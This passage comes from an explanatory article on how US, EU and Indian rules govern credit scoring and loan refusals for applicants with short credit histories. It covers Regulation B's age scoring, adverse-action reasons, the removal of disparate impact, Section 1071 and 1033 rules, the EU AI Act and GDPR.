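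One little-known rule could directly help people with short files. If an applicant asks, the lender must consider credit history that never reached a bureau, provided it would consider the same kind of history from a bureau. The 23-year-old could bring records of a loan from a credit union that doesn't report to the bureaus. A recent immigrant could try the same with records of a foreign credit card, though the commentary doesn't mention foreign records. But the rule helps only applicants who know to ask, and it doesn't require a lender to consider rent payments if the lender ignores them for everyone.

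### A model may mark her down for being 23

Age is the one protected trait that a US lender may put directly into a credit score. The scoring system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound", and it must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for their age as any younger group. If a scorecard gives 10 points to people under 30, 20 to those aged 30 to 44 and 30 to those aged 45 to 61, it must give at least 30 to everyone aged 62 or over. But it can legally give a 23-year-old 20 points fewer than a 45-year-old because of age alone.

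A lender can also build one scorecard for people in their twenties and another for everyone else. Under the commentary, this doesn't count as scoring age, because the second card covers a wide age range that includes older people.

A scoring model can include age as a factor, but a loan officer can use it only to interpret other information, such as a short time in a job for someone who has just started working. If a lender combines a score with an officer's review, the same rules apply to each part.

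A lender that uses age in its scoring system must keep checking that the system still predicts risk, using its own data once it has enough. One method suggested in the commentary is to compare delinquency rates across score ranges. The commentary doesn't require the separate tests by file thickness described earlier, so a system could pass while working badly for borrowers with little credit history. Lenders can't use race or sex as inputs, even though the audit of the fintech platform found that adding them would have corrected the platform's miscalibration.

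### The reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses an application must give reasons, but firms get weaker rights than consumers. The table summarises the rules in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

| Applicant | Lender's deadline for a decision | How the applicant gets the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 30 days after a complete application, with refusals in writing | In the notice, or on request within 60 days |
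| Startup, or firm with revenue up to $1 million | 30 days, orally or in writing | Much the same, but the lender may explain the right to ask when the firm applies |
| Firm with revenue above $1 million, or any firm seeking trade credit | A "reasonable time", orally or in writing | In writing, if the firm asks in writing within 60 days |

A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally.

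The reasons have to be specific. The lender must name the main factors that actually lowered the score. Citing internal policy or saying "You didn't reach our minimum score" isn't enough. The lender doesn't have to explain how those factors lowered the score, so a letter can give "length of credit history" as the reason.

The lender can pick those factors by finding where the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the 23-year-old gets 5 points for her card balance and 4 for her length of history. People who just passed average 15 and 8, so compared with them her main problem is the balance. All applicants average 14 and 16, so compared with them her main problem is the short history. If the letter gave only the top reason, she would think she needed to pay down her card in the first case and to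 wait in the second.

The choice is even harder with boosted trees. Her balance may count heavily only because her file is so new, and the model has no table of points that separates the effect of one from the other. The commentary accepts any method that gives results substantially similar to those of the two methods above, but both methods assume that each factor has its own score.

If an application lacks information but the lender has enough to decide, the lender can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing. It has to name what the model scored, which might be the absence of a credit record.

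The larger gap is that these rights apply mainly to refusals. If the 23-year-old asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $2,000, the lender hasn't taken "adverse action" and doesn't have to give her reasons under ECOA. Yet small limits and high rates are among the main ways a short credit history hurts people. A separate federal rule requires lenders either to tell consumers when they get worse terms because of a credit report or to give them their credit score, but it doesn't cover business loans. ECOA doesn't cover factoring, in which a firm sells its unpaid invoices. Providers of merchant cash advances also describe their product as a purchase, so a bakery refused an advance may struggle to get an explanation.

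### Neutral rules with unequal effects

For almost fifty years, Regulation B allowed challenges to a lending rule based on its unequal effects, known as disparate impact, without proof that the lender intended to discriminate. Suppose a lender required three years of credit history, and this excluded 30 percent of Hispanic applicants and 15 percent of everyone else. The lender could defend the requirement as a business necessity, but the challenge could still succeed if a less harmful rule would work about as well.

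The CFPB removed it in a rule of April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. The commentary now treats neutral criteria as illegal only if they stand in for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that trait. An applicant would have to show that the lender chose the three-year rule in order to keep Hispanic borrowers out.

The legal dispute is about how to read ECOA, whose text doesn't mention effects. The Federal Reserve added the effects test in 1977 because congressional committee reports supported it, including a Senate report under which courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB accepts that the reports support the test but gives priority to the text. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws but has never ruled on whether ECOA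 allows them.

On May 27, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Two of the plaintiffs named in the Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), BLDS and SolasAI, sell services for testing lending models for discrimination, so they also have a commercial interest. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the case as pending. Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may not be liable for what they did in the meantime, because ECOA protects those who followed an official interpretation in good faith.

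The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026), another legal blog, notes that the CFPB's rule doesn't change that act or state law. These laws may not help the bakery, because a loan for ovens isn't a housing loan and state protections vary.

People with short credit files have probably lost less from the removal of the old test than the headlines suggest, at least in court. A lender could often have defended a minimum history requirement by showing that, among applicants with clean records, newcomers default more, as in the earlier example. The test may have mattered more before any lawsuit, because it gave lenders a reason to look for a model that was about as accurate and excluded fewer people. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that removing the test increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms.

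Under the same rule, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. But the commentary still lists credit inexperience as an example of a need such a program could meet.

### Small-business data with the reasons left out

Section 1071 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to report their small-business credit applications to the CFPB. The data could eventually show which firms lenders turn down. But the CFPB has delayed its rule carrying out this requirement and dropped much of the data that would be most useful for studying startups.

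The CFPB published the current version of its Section 1071 small business lending rule on May 1, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026) reports that the agency now thinks its 2023 rule covered too many products, lenders, firms and data points to succeed in the long run, and that it prefers an "incremental" approach. Lenders must start collecting data on January 1, 2028. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* says they will first report it in 2029 and lists some of the items the CFPB dropped, including the reasons for refusals, prices and the number of workers.

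Without the reasons for refusals, researchers won't be able to tell whether a lender refused a bakery because of its owner's short credit file or its weak sales. They also need loan prices to see whether approved newcomers pay more than their risk justifies.

The rule also covers only lenders that made at least 1,000 qualifying small-business loans in each of 2026 and 2027. Many community banks will fall below that threshold, even though the FDIC's survey suggests that small banks are more willing than large ones to lend to startups. The CFPB will decide what data to release only after at least a year of collection, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

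The case for starting small is reasonable, because a community bank that makes 200 business loans a year would have to buy software and train staff to report them, and might respond by making fewer small loans. But the CFPB could have exempted small lenders and still asked large lenders for prices and reasons, which they already need for their own decisions.

### Who controls the bank statements?

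Cash-flow lending depends on access to account data. Section 1033 of the same 2010 law requires banks to give consumers their transaction data on request, subject to CFPB rules. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Open Banking* lists cash-flow-based lending among the services that this sharing makes possible.

The detailed open banking rules are unsettled. The CFPB finalised them in October 2024, with a first compliance deadline of June 30, 2026. American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* reports that a federal judge in Kentucky then barred the agency from enforcing them. The judge reasoned that this would not harm the CFPB, since it intended to rewrite the rules anyway. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026)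 describes this as generally one of the last steps before a proposal goes out for public comment, so a final rule was still some time away.

The agency had reopened four questions: who may request data on a consumer's behalf, whether banks may charge for it, and how to handle security and privacy. Fees matter most for small loans. If a bank charged $5 for each applicant's data and a lender approved one applicant in three, the data would cost $15 per loan made. That is 3 percent of a $500 loan but only 0.015 percent of a $100,000 one. The 2024 rules banned such fees. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* expects them to be a main point of contention in the rewrite. Banks can reply that someone has to pay for running secure data systems.

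The bakery's problem is more basic, because the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* describes the right as covering consumer financial products. That would include the owner's personal account but apparently not her company's, even though business accounts are the ones that improved predictions for young firms in the two studies of fintech lenders. She can still download her statements and send them to the lender, but this is slower and makes forgery easier.

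### Europe protects people more than companies

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems used to assess the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A company isn't a natural person. If the 23-year-old opened her bakery in Lisbon as a sole trader, a machine-learning model that scored her would seem to count as high-risk. If she set up a company first, the same model would not, unless it also scored her personally, perhaps as guarantor. It is less clear whether a plain logistic scorecard counts as AI under the act. If it doesn't, a lender could avoid the act's duties for high-risk systems by continuing to use one.

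Those duties include human oversight, record-keeping and training data that is representative enough of the people the lender intends to score. The data requirement comes closer to addressing the problem of short credit files than anything in ECOA, but a lender can't easily collect repayment records for people it has always refused. Someone who is turned down can also ask what part the AI system played in the decision.

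The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check the date in the amended text.

Data-protection law already gives people some of the same rights. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally object to decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract requires it, but even then they can usually ask for a human to review the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the credit bureaus' argument that they only supplied a score and the lender decided. The case concerned a woman who had been refused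 a loan and wanted to know how the German bureau SCHUFA had scored her.

The ruling matters for people with short credit histories because a lender is likely to rely on the score when it has little other information about them. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer refused a phone contract of about €10 a month, the court added that the explanation must show how the company actually used the person's data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

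A revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, goes further for ordinary consumer loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, she can ask to have a person explain the assessment and review the decision. The lender also can't use data from social networks. These rules don't cover companies applying for business loans.

### India addresses first-time borrowers directly

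American and European discrimination law does not treat borrowers without a credit history as a protected group, but Indian regulators have addressed them more directly. The finance ministry told parliament in August 2025 that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had advised lenders not to reject first-time borrowers just because they have no credit history. This advice is weaker than a ban, and a lender can usually find another reason to refuse.

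Indian banks must also direct 7.5 percent of their lending, as regulators measure it, to very small firms. This target makes it costly for a bank to adopt a model that excludes all such firms. It does little for startups, since a bank can meet it by lending to very small firms that have traded for twenty years.

In November 2026 the chairman of the State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, warned that AI must not exclude small and new-to-credit borrowers. Such a warning has some influence, but it gives refused applicants no right they can enforce.

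### Do explanations and appeals justify their cost?

Supporters of stronger rights argue that applicants can't correct a mistake they don't know about. This argument is most convincing when the applicant has information that the model lacks. If the 23-year-old learned from a letter that her short history was the problem, she could ask the lender to count her unreported credit-union loan, and a reviewer could check it in minutes. An explanation is much less useful if her file is complete but short, because she learns only that she has to wait.

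American law requires lenders to give reasons for a rejection, but it generally doesn't require anyone to reconsider the application. The European right to a review could therefore help newcomers more than a better rejection letter would, if the reviewer is allowed to consider new evidence. A reviewer who sees only the same fourteen months of payments and the same score has little basis for a different decision.

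The opposing argument is that compliance costs keep lenders on older models or out of small loans. Suppose it costs $300,000 a year to validate a machine-learning model, document it and generate reliable reasons for refusals. That is $3 per loan for a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year and $300 for one that makes 1,000. The smaller lender may buy a standard credit score instead, and that score may be least informative about these applicants. Zhao and Cochran noted that many banks already restrict their machine-learning models to keep them explainable.

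This argument is stronger against testing and paperwork than against giving reasons. Lenders have had to give reasons for decades, and credit scoring spread anyway. Some testing would pay for itself, because a lender that discovers it has been refusing good borrowers can lend to them. But a small lender may have too few loans to startups to find this out, however much it spends. Regulators could reduce that burden by letting small lenders pool their results or rely on tests by the company that sold them the model, although Regulation B still calls for a lender whose scoring system uses age to validate that system on its own data.
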